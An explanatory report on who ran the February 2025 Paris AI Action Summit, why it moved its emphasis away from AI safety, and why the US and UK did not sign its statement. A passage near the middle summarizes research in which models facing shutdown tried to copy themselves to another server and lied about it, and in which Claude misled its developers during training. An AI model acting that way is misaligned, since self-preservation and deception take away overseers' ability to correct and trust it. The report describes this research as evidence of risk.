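# Hosts and organizers of the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

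## Who ran the Paris AI Action Summit, and what did each of them do?

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired it. It was the third in a series of government summits on AI, and it closed with the non-binding Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris Statement). Dozens of countries, including China, signed the statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

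The summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government focused on the worst risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Such models might help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction. Operators might also lose control of an AI system, meaning that it acts against their intentions and they can no longer stop or correct it. About 100 people attended from 29 governments, a handful of AI companies and the research world. They issued a joint declaration and commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a scientific report on AI risks. Several companies also promised governments early access to new models for safety testing. In May 2024, Britain and South Korea co-hosted a follow-up in Seoul, where 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to identify, assess and manage the risks of their own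 systems.

France offered to host the summit. "We volunteered," Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, told the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025), she told French members of parliament on 5 February 2025 that Macron had made the decision more than a year earlier, after Bletchley. He therefore made it before the Seoul meeting took place.

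More than 1,000 people took part in the Paris summit, and they came from over 100 countries, according to the Paris Statement as published by the Prime Minister of Canada. Almost 1,000 attended on the first day, before the leaders' session, according to a report on the website of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Bouverot told the deputies that the Grand Palais, the exhibition hall that housed the summit, could not hold everyone who wanted to come.

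### Macron and the French state

These summits have no founding treaty or permanent staff, so the host decides most things, including the topics and the guest list. Macron hosted the Paris summit himself. He chose the envoy and invited Modi to co-chair. He held a dinner for the leaders at the Élysée Palace on 10 February, closed the first day with a speech, and presided over the second day's plenary with Modi. The foreign ministry coordinated the rest of the government, and Digital Europe, a European Union funding programme, contributed to organizing the summit.

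He had worked on AI policy for some time. In 2018 the mathematician Cédric Villani delivered a report on AI that recommended research funding and regional research clusters, and a national strategy followed. The summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* puts spending under that strategy at 2.5 billion euros by early 2025. Some of the money went to four research institutes with 40 chairs and 300 doctoral contracts. The state also acquired a public supercomputer, Jean Zay, in 2019, and later set up nine university clusters with a total of 360 million euros.

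The kit is promotional, which is a reason to be cautious about its figures. It credits France with more than 1,000 AI start-ups on one page and with 590 (in 2023) two pages later. It does show how Macron wanted people to see AI. In his foreword, he calls the future of AI a political issue, "one of sovereignty and strategic independence", and asks for both support for French and European companies and benefits for everyone.

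### Bouverot, the special envoy

Bouverot earned a doctorate in AI at the École normale supérieure in Paris in the early 1990s, decided that the technology would not change society soon, and went into telecommunications. She spent about 20 years at the operator Orange, then became director general of the GSMA, the global association of mobile phone operators, a job that she has said was also diplomacy. She then ran Morpho, a French maker of facial recognition and other biometric systems, until its sale in 2017, and later co-founded a nonprofit for responsible AI.

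Bouverot returned to government work through France's AI Commission, which she co-chaired with the economist Philippe Aghion. Their report, *AI: Our Ambition for France*, reached Macron in March 2024. She was still finishing it when one of his aides telephoned to offer her the unpaid post of special envoy. She thus went from advising France on how to become an AI power to preparing an international summit about AI for everybody, which can be seen as ordinary continuity or as a conflict of purposes. She told the deputies that the summit had a clear economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI.

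Bouverot consulted very widely. A steering committee gave general direction and met five times. Its members came from some 40 countries and international institutions according to the press kit, or some 30 according to the foreign ministry's page, France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Under it, five working groups with more than 700 members met from the summer of 2024. Over 500 organizations took part in five meetings for civil society, and there were about 100 preparatory events around the world. Bouverot also travelled to Germany, to Washington and to the United Nations in New York. Part of the work was following political changes. In mid-December 2024 she met a South Korean official, days after the country's president had declared martial law and parliament had impeached him. South Korea badly wanted to attend, but nobody could say who would represent it. The French government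 had also fallen earlier that month.

The hundreds of participants in the consultation seem to have filled in an agenda whose outline already existed. In July 2024 Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that the team was still gathering ideas, and that this was "not France going to tell the world what to do". But in the same interview she already had her tracks, and she named the main result she wanted, an initiative for public-interest AI. This meant data, tools and models built as shared goods, especially for people and languages that the market serves poorly. She said people asked for this wherever she went, which may well be true.

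### The five theme envoys

Each working group had its own envoy, who was responsible for one theme. The table is based on the press kit's description of the groups just before the summit.

| Theme | Envoy | Who took part, and to what end |
|---|---|---|
| Public-interest AI | Martin Tisné | Over 200 people, to prepare a global platform for shared data, open models and citizen participation |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Nearly 40 representatives of governments, employers, unions and researchers, to link up observatories that track AI's effect on jobs |
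| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Over 150 organizations in 20 countries, on business uses, copyright, languages and energy consumption |
| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Over 20 states, some 50 civil society groups and some 30 companies, on safety, cybersecurity and manipulated information |
| Global governance | Henri Verdier, with India as co-chair of the group | 70 partners, to survey existing rules and bodies and the gaps between them |

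Safety had been the whole subject at Bletchley, but in Paris it was part of one of five themes. Poupard's group was responsible for reviewing what companies had promised at the earlier summits, though Bouverot had said in July 2024 that she wanted no further voluntary commitments. Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs, was the only serving diplomat among the five theme leads. Only Tisné's platform became an institution, Current AI.

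### Chappaz, the minister

Clara Chappaz held the government's AI portfolio. Accounts of the summit often get her title wrong, partly because it changed shortly beforehand. In September 2024 she became secretary of state for artificial intelligence and digital affairs, under the minister for higher education and research. On 23 December 2024, in a new government, she was promoted to minister delegate for the same subjects. A decree of 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit opened, set out her powers. HATVP (2026), the French authority on ethics in public life, gives her full title as minister delegate to the minister for the economy, finance and industrial and digital sovereignty, with responsibility for artificial intelligence and digital affairs, which reflects AI's move from the research ministry to the economics ministry.

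Clara Chappaz's background is in business. Her OECD speaker biography, *Clara Chappaz*, lists e-commerce start-ups in Asia, a Harvard MBA and a period as sales director of Vestiaire Collective, a second-hand fashion platform. From 2021 she led the French Tech Mission, the state's agency for start-ups.

Chappaz's part in the summit was smaller than her title suggests, since Bouverot, who reported to the president, was in charge of the preparation. Chappaz brought in the French laboratories and companies. The French government's *SOMMET POUR L'ACTION SUR L'INTELLIGENCE ARTIFICIELLE* (2024) records that she launched the "Convergence IA" challenges in November 2024 with Bouverot and Bruno Bonnell, who ran the state's investment programme. These were 35 projects meant to showcase academic and industrial work on AI.

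As minister, Chappaz presented INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, and launched Dare AI, a plan to bring the technology into wider use, according to The Big Whale's *Clara Chappaz*. An institute like INESIA tests models but does not license them. Neither measure put new duties on companies, which suggests she saw safety mainly as a way to help firms trust AI and buy it.

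### A week with a summit at the end

The summit's two official days came at the end of a longer programme. It began with a scientific conference at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris on 6 and 7 February, followed by a weekend of public events on AI and culture. On Monday 10 February, company heads, researchers, campaigners, artists and officials gathered at the Grand Palais for talks and round tables, many of them held in parallel. Heads of state and government met in plenary on Tuesday 11 February. The same day, the start-up campus Station F held a business day for companies and investors, and about 250 to 300 AI developers and security specialists rehearsed their response to a cyberattack on AI systems.

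### Modi and India

India's role as co-chair became public in January 2025, about a month before the summit, but its work on the event had started earlier. India sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and it co-chaired the group on global governance. Macron invited India to co-chair the summit, and Modi thanked him for the invitation in his speech.

The organizers' press kit announced India as co-chair without giving a reason, so what follows is inference. The organizers argued for a more inclusive summit on the grounds that seven countries took part in all the main international initiatives on AI, while 119 took part in none. France was one of the seven, so a French president chairing a summit on inclusion alone would have had an obvious problem. Sharing the chair with India, which has 1.4 billion citizens and has long claimed to speak for the Global South (the poorer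 and emerging countries), went a long way toward solving it. India was also unlikely to press for strict rules. In March 2024 its government had told companies to seek permission before deploying certain AI models, but it backed down soon after, when the industry objected.

Modi gave the opening address of the plenary on 11 February, and the text from India's Prime Minister's Office sets out India's position. He began with an example of how bias in AI can leave people out. If an AI app is asked to draw someone writing with the left hand, he said, it will most likely draw a right-handed writer, because right-handers dominate the training data.

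He then broadened the meaning of governance. It is "not just about managing risks and rivalries", he said, but also about promoting innovation and "about ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South", where countries lack computing power, talent, data and money. This broader definition is central to the speech. At Bletchley, governing AI had mainly meant restraining the few companies at the frontier. If governance includes access, countries without frontier laboratories also have a stake in it and can claim a share of the resources. He therefore called for pooled resources, "open-source systems that enhance trust and transparency", which anyone can inspect and reuse, and "quality data sets, free from biases". He also wanted models that are small and cheap to run, and pointed out that the human brain writes poetry on less power than most lightbulbs use.

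He spoke briefly about jobs, calling their loss AI's "most feared disruption" but saying history shows that "work does not disappear due to technology"; it changes, and people need retraining. He offered no argument that what was true of past machines will hold for systems that can do most of what an office worker does.

Modi's speech touched on the concerns of the Bletchley summit only once, near the end. "Some people worry about machines becoming superior in intelligence to humans," he said, but "no one holds the key to our collective future and shared destiny" except humans themselves. This is unobjectionable as a statement about responsibility, but it assumes the point in dispute, because people who fear loss of control worry that humans might hand over the key or have it taken from them. He did call for common standards to "address risks", and he named cybersecurity, disinformation and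 deepfakes.

Modi also used much of his address to advertise India, fairly openly, and India could supply much of what he asked of the world. He said it had built digital public infrastructure for its whole population at very low cost, was developing its own large language model, and gave start-ups and researchers affordable computing power through a public-private scheme. He added that India was "ready to share its experience and expertise".

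In a short closing address, Modi welcomed the French initiatives on public-interest and sustainable AI, according to India's Prime Minister's Office. He asked for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, to become "truly global in nature", with more room for the Global South's priorities. He also said that "India would be happy to host the next Summit." The Embassy of India in Paris (2025) reported the offer as settled that same day, writing that India "will be hosting".

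India gave the first speech of the plenary, took part in the governance group, and secured the next summit, which made it the first host from the Global South. It made no policy concessions and took on no legal obligations in return.

### Where they were by late 2026

Bouverot is still the president's special envoy for AI and chair of the board of the École normale supérieure, according to the Tokyo Forum's *Anne BOUVEROT*, a speaker page for the 2026 event. In London in October 2025, she told Context's *Q&A* that France meant to put the protection of children from social media and AI on the agenda of its G7 presidency. The following month she was in New Delhi ahead of India's summit. In France, she and Poupard co-chair the Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique, which advises the government on AI. According to the French AI and Digital Council's *The AI and Digital Council*,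 its members were appointed in September 2025 for two years, unpaid.

Chappaz has changed jobs more often. She left the government in October 2025, and Anne Le Hénanff has since taken over the ministerial post. A decree of 10 December 2025 made Chappaz ambassador for digital affairs and artificial intelligence, a wider version of Verdier's old job. She held the post for about eight months and was responsible for France's positions at the G7, the G20, the United Nations and the AI summits. Perreau (2026), in *Clara Chappaz*, reported on 24 July 2026 that she was going to work directly for Macron, and FW.MEDIA's *L'ELYSEE, VIGINUM, SANOFI, SPORE.BIO, CAILABS* (2026) describes her new post as adviser on attractiveness (drawing foreign investment), digital affairs and AI. The diplomat Adrien Abecassis succeeded her as ambassador on 24 August, according to Satellifacts' *Adrien Abecassis* (2026).

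Modi's government held its summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organized it. More than 100 countries sent delegations, which included over 20 heads of state and about 60 ministers, and Macron spoke at the opening. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

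## Why did the organizers move the emphasis from safety to action and inclusion?

The shift began before Donald Trump won the 2024 election, so it was not a response to his return to the White House three weeks before the summit or his repeal of his predecessor's executive order on AI. Bouverot was already using the name "AI action summit" on 19 July 2024, when she told the Washington AI Network that nobody knew how the American election would turn out. France was also not the first host to drop the word "safety". Pouget (2024) pointed out in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that South Korea had left it out of the name of its own summit that May and had made innovation and inclusion core themes.

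French doubts about extreme risks go back further. The AI Commission that Bouverot co-chaired published its report in March 2024, and Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, read it as largely dismissing those risks as hype. The commission called existential risks from powerful AI hypothetical and did not want them to drive policy. It worried more about the concentration of power over AI, disruption to jobs, and the loss of languages and cultures. The Paris summit's programme was close to that list, so its emphasis seems to reflect the commission's earlier view more than a change in French thinking.

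Trump could still have influenced the tone. When Bouverot appeared before French deputies on 5 February 2025, one asked about a round table on "efficient" AI governance, noting that Trump had just created a department of efficiency under Elon Musk. She replied that the organizers had settled the titles well over two weeks earlier, and not for political reasons, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025).

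### What the organizers said

When asked in July 2024 whether she had changed the summit's name to reach more people, Bouverot gave two other reasons. She said safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks", which kept people from "being on the front foot". She also wanted to show, after two summits, that governments were "not just meeting to meet". She said the earlier hosts had done well at bringing people together and agreeing on voluntary commitments, but at some point one had to "move to concrete actions".

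The second reason, wanting results, does not support the first, because it is not a reason to focus on something other than safety. It could just as well have led to firmer safety commitments. Bouverot partly recognized this. When her interviewer objected that nobody checks voluntary commitments, she agreed and said the way forward was technical standards and public reporting on how each company measures up. She also wanted test results published, except those that bear on national security, so that countries without a testing institute could stay informed.

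Her case for a wider agenda was better. She did not want "a conversation for the happy few", and people in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia kept asking her for computing power, data and practical training. Modi, the co-chair, made much the same case. If a summit discusses frontier models or red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, she asked, "What does that mean for citizens around the world?" She would rather talk about detecting cancer. She thought some jobs would vanish and others appear, but about 80 percent would change, which meant retraining people and negotiating with unions. The organizers were also worried about energy, and in the AI Action Summit press kit they cited forecasts that the AI sector would need ten times as much in 2026 as in 2023. Nearly every government has to deal with jobs and electricity, while only about half a dozen had a company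 that had signed the Seoul commitments.

The change in emphasis reflected a view that the danger in AI depends on where it is used. On the day of the interview, a faulty CrowdStrike software update had grounded flights around the world, and the interviewer asked Bouverot whether it put more pressure on her. She answered that chatbots were "not critical systems", since losing access to one is annoying but does not delay a plane. She thought scrutiny should focus on how a particular industry uses a model, with procedures like those airlines already apply to other new technology. The British hosts at Bletchley had started from the premise that some capabilities are dangerous in themselves, whoever has the model and whatever its intended use. Much of the later dispute about Paris stemmed from this difference.

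### What became of safety

The organizers wrote in the press kit that "no subject will be avoided" and named "the safety of models" among the subjects. They planned work on serious risks from malicious use under the theme of trust, but their agenda did not include the possibility that an AI system could escape human control.

Shortly before the summit, Bouverot explained the omission by saying, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She said Bletchley had taken place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, in "a bit of a science fiction moment", and that the world had since moved on to tangible effects. "We didn't make that change in the global discourse," she added. This is hard to reconcile with what she had said in July, when she explained the new name by saying "we wanted something else".

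The phrase about science fiction was deliberate. In her introduction to the press kit, she called for "a shift from science fiction to reality", and banners in the main hall of the Grand Palais read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet.

The slogan was awkward because scientists led by Yoshua Bengio had just published the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, at the end of January 2025, with the backing of 30 countries. Accounts differ on the report's role at the summit. *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*, from the British trade body techUK, counted it among four key developments. Campos and Touzet said the summit sidelined the roughly 100 people who wrote it. An account on the ITU website called the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit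 that preferred "tools not rules", and said a former Chinese ambassador to Britain had suggested "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

These accounts are compatible because they describe different parts of the summit. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli wrote that Bengio appeared at one side event after another, and that some of those events dealt specifically with loss of human control. She found much less emphasis on safety in the leaders' speeches and the official documents. The Paris Statement lists safety among the qualities that AI should have, but EPC's *The Paris Summit* noted that it included no substantial safety commitments.

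The organizers deserve more criticism for a smaller omission. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the Paris summit, setting out which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. Caroli reported that many of the companies did publish, but none presented its framework at the summit. According to Campos and Touzet, the programme left no room for follow-up. Bouverot had said summits should deliver concrete results with deadlines. The frameworks were such a result, and a session on them would have taken an hour or two.

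Outside the summit, the French state took AI safety more seriously. It announced INESIA, its evaluation institute, about a week before the summit. A French Foreign Ministry briefing written after the summit cites "the most extreme risks" as a reason for ambitious international work on trust in AI. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) reports that France had also issued a joint declaration with China in May 2024 that dealt with safety and existential risks.

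### What others thought France wanted

Critics and analysts offered less idealistic explanations, most of them involving French industry. The one that goes back furthest concerns Mistral, a Paris start-up that builds language models, many of which anyone can download. It is France's best hope of competing with the American labs. In late 2023, while the European Union was finishing its AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the rules for powerful general-purpose models. Opponents of those rules argued that they could put Mistral out of business. France "almost sank" the law, in Pouget's words, and according to Neuillé voted for it only after winning amendments.

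Pouget traced this resistance to a suspicion, expressed in the French commission's report, that talk of extreme risk helps justify rules that only the largest companies, most of them American, can afford to follow. The commission's example was a US order requiring providers of computing power to tell the US government when foreigners train powerful models. It described the order as a means of slowing foreign AI, easing economic espionage and reinforcing American dominance. The United States had also imposed reporting duties on its own AI companies, but this did not seem to change the commission's view.

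This argument is more than a cover for lobbying, because if safety rules entrench a few firms, open models and shared data are a remedy for one of AI's dangers. But a country with a promising challenger to those firms would like to believe it, and Pouget warned that France would have to persuade others that it was not "simply about protecting France's own would-be international AI champions".

The Chinese company DeepSeek upset the markets with a cheap and capable model in January 2025, too late to explain the new agenda. But Bouverot did use DeepSeek as an argument, telling the deputies it showed that open source was a cheaper and more agile route for newcomers, and that France and Europe could use it to build a "third way" between the Americans and the Chinese. At the same hearing Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the foreign ministry speaking for himself, pointed out that DeepSeek was not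 fully open, since it had not released all its data.

Macron himself gave the remaining explanation, investment and lighter regulation. When he closed the first day on 10 February, Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, told his audience that "you have to choose Europe and France for AI", and that "this is exactly what this summit is about". He announced 109 billion euros of private investment. A good friend across the ocean liked to say "drill, baby, drill", he said, but in France it was "plug, baby, plug". He said France had 35 sites ready for data centres, got more than 75 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, and had exported about 90 terawatt-hours the year before.

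Macron then turned to rules, saying that Europe was "most of the time too slow" and had to "synchronize with the rest of the world" (many news reports had "resynchronise"). His model was the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, which France had finished within five years of the 2019 fire by setting a date, putting one person in charge and streamlining procedures. He promised the same approach for data centres and for authorizations to bring AI products to market. "Let's rush," he said. Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit* quotes a similar promise to industry from the European commissioner Henna Virkkunen: "We will cut red tape". Macron also promised to defend copyright, human creativity and children, but the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the official text of his speech.

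Macron's tone changed the following day. Speaking to the other leaders soon after Vance had attacked European regulation, he replied, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," according to the Oman Observer's *AI development ‘needs rules’, says Macron* (2025). Anadolu Agency's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025) reports him saying that if governments broke people's trust, "AI will divide the world", and in a few years many citizens would refuse it. He also asked for a framework to keep anyone from using AI "for mass control or destruction".

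The two speeches are just about compatible, since a president can want fewer and simpler rules and still want some. Neuillé sees in France's AI policy Macron's old habit of holding two positions at once, "en même temps" ("at the same time"). Here Macron gave one position to investors on Monday and the other to statesmen on Tuesday. But even on Tuesday he presented rules mainly as a way to make people accept the technology, and the catastrophe he named was one that people would cause on purpose by using AI. This matches Bouverot's view that the danger lies in how AI is used.

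The motives others attributed to the organizers are well supported, though they do not show that the stated ones were false. Bouverot wanted both to widen access to AI and to raise France's profile. A large, optimistic summit served both aims, and a summit about losing control of AI would have been a poor place to promote data centres.

### The quarrel over whether Paris sidelined safety

Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks, complained that the French were "taking a summit that was focused on safety and turning it away". To him it looked like "a French industry fair". Macron's first speech largely supports that description, but it does not fit the hundreds of people who had worked on jobs, languages and public data and were not there to sell anything.

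Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, thought that downgrading safety signaled to companies that France would not put obligations on them. Bouverot answered that companies already had "quite a lot of commitments" and that the useful work now was to make these compatible with one another and with the law. Her point was fair, since the first provisions of the AI Act had taken effect on 2 February. But aligning commitments does little good if nobody checks whether companies keep them. As Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI said, "Commitments without follow-ups might just be empty words". The organizers could also have tried his suggestion for combining both agendas, which was to share AI's benefits with countries that agree in return to follow good safety practice.

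Some researchers, by contrast, had found Bletchley too narrow. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who attended, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that this concern had "drowned out a lot of the other types of concerns" and did not translate into anything policymakers could do now. Their criticism of the British summit does not amount to an endorsement of the French one. Mitchell's first point is strong, because people were already suffering from biased algorithms and disinformation, and governments have limited attention. But it is a reason to add subjects, and Paris had room for them in its parallel sessions. Her second point was out of date by 2025, because concern about extreme risks had already led to testing institutes, early access to models and the Seoul frameworks.

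Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thought there was little time left, having said at Davos in January that AI might surpass people at almost everything as early as the following year. His forecast could be discounted because he sells the product he was describing, and grand forecasts help to raise money. Bengio, who had no product to sell, said that he "completely" embraced the French aim of spreading AI's benefits, but that the promises made at Bletchley and Seoul, though helpful, fell far short of what was necessary. He invoked the precautionary principle for loss of control, under which governments guard against a grave harm before scientists agree that it is coming, as they have done with the environment and human cloning.

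Bouverot wanted to work "from the level of scientific consensus, whatever level of consensus is reached". Under her rule, disagreement among experts is a reason to wait, whereas Bengio considers it a reason to act if the possible harm is large enough. A well-known weakness of his rule is that someone can always describe another catastrophe, and the French would add that one should ask which companies profit from the precautions. The weakness of hers is that consensus about a new technology may arrive after the harm. Bengio needed only a place for safety on the summit's main programme, which did not require settling this argument and would have taken very little away from the other four themes.

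### Was there "no evidence"?

Bouverot was right in a narrow sense. No AI system had escaped its operators' control by February 2025, and the first International AI Safety Report recorded broad agreement that existing systems could not do so.

But she said there was no evidence of the *risk*, and that was wrong. Two months before the summit, the research group Apollo Research had published tests in which leading models, in a made-up scenario, found plans to shut them down. Some tried to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied when the researchers asked about it afterwards. In the same month, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research showed that a version of the model Claude would strategically mislead its developers during training. The scenarios were artificial and no model escaped, but the results were still early evidence of the risk. Bengio's report also described experts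 as deeply divided over how likely loss of control was in the coming years. She had promised to follow the scientific consensus, so she should have reported that division.

Her claim has looked weaker since. In the report's second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and his colleagues still judged that current systems could not escape human control. But they found that the systems were improving at the relevant skills and more often recognized when they were being tested.

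Macron and Bouverot's statements later in 2025 suggest continuity in their priorities. The G7 priority Bouverot announced, protecting children, again concerned how people use AI. In November, Macron was still asking for simpler European rules and faster investment in innovation, according to Science|Business.

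## What did JD Vance say, and why did the US and UK not sign?

Vance spoke to the leaders' plenary on 11 February, after Modi and before Macron. It was his first trip abroad as vice president. The speech, transcribed in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), lasted about 15 minutes. He told the leaders he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He did not mention the Paris Statement, which his government declined to sign the same day.

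### The speech

Vance made four points about American policy. He said the Trump administration would keep American AI "the gold standard" and make the United States the partner of choice for other countries. It would avoid excessive regulation, which he said "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". It would keep American AI free from ideological bias and would not let it become a tool of censorship. It would also make sure that AI created jobs for American workers.

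Vance gave two examples of bad regulation, both European laws that are not mainly about AI. He said the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle illegal and harmful content, made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He argued that keeping an adult from an opinion was different from protecting a child from a predator. He also said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, imposed endless legal costs on small firms and led some to block European users. He did not name the AI Act, but he warned governments considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies that America "cannot and will not accept that".

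He also questioned the motives of those who ask for regulation. He said that the loudest demands often come from companies that already lead the market, and that governments should therefore ask whether a safety rule serves the public or those companies. The French AI Commission had voiced the same suspicion about American firms a year earlier. The question is sensible to ask of any lobbyist, but it does not settle whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a rule that the public also needs.

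As an example of bias, Vance recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. Google had made that mistake, and its chief executive was in the audience, according to Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, a copy of a report in The Times. Vance promised that the administration would "ensure" American systems were free of such bias. That promise fits badly with the rest of the speech, because somebody in government would have to decide which answers are biased.

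Vance did not name China, but he clearly meant it when he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI, used it for surveillance and propaganda, and exported cheap, subsidized cameras and 5G equipment. He said partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, a reprint from The Guardian, reports that the Chinese vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat yards away. Vance's speech described Macron's dinner the evening before as "lovely", but the Times report on Storyfa says he had walked out of it in protest at Chinese comments.

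Vance promised workers higher wages, AI training in schools and "a seat at the table" whenever the federal government makes a major policy decision. He said AI "will never replace human beings", arguing that its most immediate uses, from law to manufacturing, almost all supplement people's work. That may have been a fair description of early 2025, but it cannot show that AI will never replace people.

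The best-known line of the speech is "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Near the end, Vance qualified it by saying that not all safety concerns "go out the window, but focus matters". He also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI instead of strangling it, which his government would not accept a year later.

Vance and Macron both wanted lighter rules and plentiful power for AI. Vance welcomed the "deregulatory flavor" of the summit's conversations. He said AI needed reliable power and complained that too many friendly countries were removing it from their grids. That complaint fits Germany, which had closed its last reactors in 2023, much better than France. The two men differed over whether rules hold AI back or help people accept it, and over China, which Macron wanted among the signatories.

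### What the signatories agreed to

The Paris Statement is a short text with six priorities. The signatories wanted to:

- widen access to AI;
- make it open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- encourage innovation while avoiding market concentration;
- shape its effect on jobs for the better;
- make it "sustainable for people and the planet";
- coordinate international governance.

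As ways to deliver on these, they cited the new public-interest AI platform, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories for AI's effects on work.

The statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promise to keep working on transparency and on risks to "information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. They mention neither weapons nor loss of control. In Seoul, governments had agreed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would become severe, and they hoped to have proposals ready for discussion before Paris. The signatories dropped this unfinished task, and Transformer's *Leaked*, an article in an AI newsletter, pointed out that the thresholds were missing altogether.

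The United Nations is much more prominent. The signatories acknowledged General Assembly resolutions, the ethics recommendation of UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had adopted in 2024. They "reaffirmed their commitment" to start two bodies planned in the compact, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel. This is the closest the statement comes to an obligation, and UN members had already taken it on. Elsewhere the signatories mostly "recognize", "underline" and "take notes".

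### Did American objections change the text?

Readers can check the final statement against two earlier versions. In the week before the summit, Transformer published a complete draft dated 30 January. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a copy for national delegations, is dated 7 February. The final version is on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada.

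The draft of 30 January matches the final text almost word for word. The organizers filled in the number of participating countries and spelled out an abbreviation. The Council's copy differs a little more. It has a footnote limiting the statement to civil uses of AI, and a sentence about "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance" replaces the other two versions' sentence about taking note of discussions elsewhere. Either the drafters made these changes and then reversed them, or the Council had circulated a different working version.

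According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, The Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had set conditions that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Of these, the final text omits only existential risk, which the draft of 30 January had already left out. Bouverot saw no evidence for such risks, so she hardly needed American pressure to omit them. Everything else the Americans reportedly disliked stayed in, so their objections seem to have changed nothing of substance after that draft, and the organizers preferred their text to an American signature. Washington may have influenced earlier drafts, but Trump had been in office for only ten days when the January draft was written.

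### Who signed

The list of signatories on the Canadian prime minister's website has 60 names: 58 countries (including the Vatican), the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Times counted 61 countries, and many others repeated that number. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gave the number of countries as 60, which matches the list if the two organizations are counted as countries. The Élysée said on the day that more governments might still join, which may be why the totals differ.

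Of the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey are missing from the list of Paris signatories, as are the United States and the United Kingdom. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several countries from the Bletchley process "had refused to sign", but he did not name them, and some may just not have got round to signing. The American and British refusals stood out because the UK had founded the summit series and the US had most of the leading companies. All other G7 members signed.

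### Why the United States refused

The US government does not appear to have published a reason for not signing the summit statement. That leaves press reports, which readers can check against the statement's text and what American officials said later.

Of the explanations for the US refusal, the objection to "inclusive and sustainable" has the best support. The Times reported that American officials had pushed to remove such language. Transformer had predicted a refusal on similar grounds, because the draft was full of references to diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, and the new administration was hostile to all three. A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, more or less confirmed this explanation. In his speech to the next summit, in New Delhi, he called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses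 for bureaucracy (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

The reported objection to the United Nations is nearly as convincing. The only evidence from the time is a single newspaper report, but Kratsios told the same audience, "We totally reject global governance of AI". He cited the UN's Global Dialogue, which the Paris signatories had promised to start, as his example of a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear".

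It is harder to tell whether the United States objected to the environment as a subject or to the word "sustainable". The United States later signed a declaration that acknowledges AI's growing demands on energy and natural resources, so it was willing to address the subject. It probably objected to making sustainability a goal of AI policy.

Other explanations are weaker. Existential risk cannot have been the obstacle, since the statement does not mention it, and the statement contains no regulation of the kind Vance attacked. A year later his government signed a text alongside China, Russia and Iran, so China's signature is a less likely obstacle, though it might have bothered him after such a speech.

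### Why the United Kingdom refused

A spokesman for the prime minister said the UK did not sign because the statement "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The government agreed with much of the statement but thought it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". When a member of the House of Lords asked about the decision that July, Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, gave almost the same answer in writing and added that the government still intended to legislate on AI.

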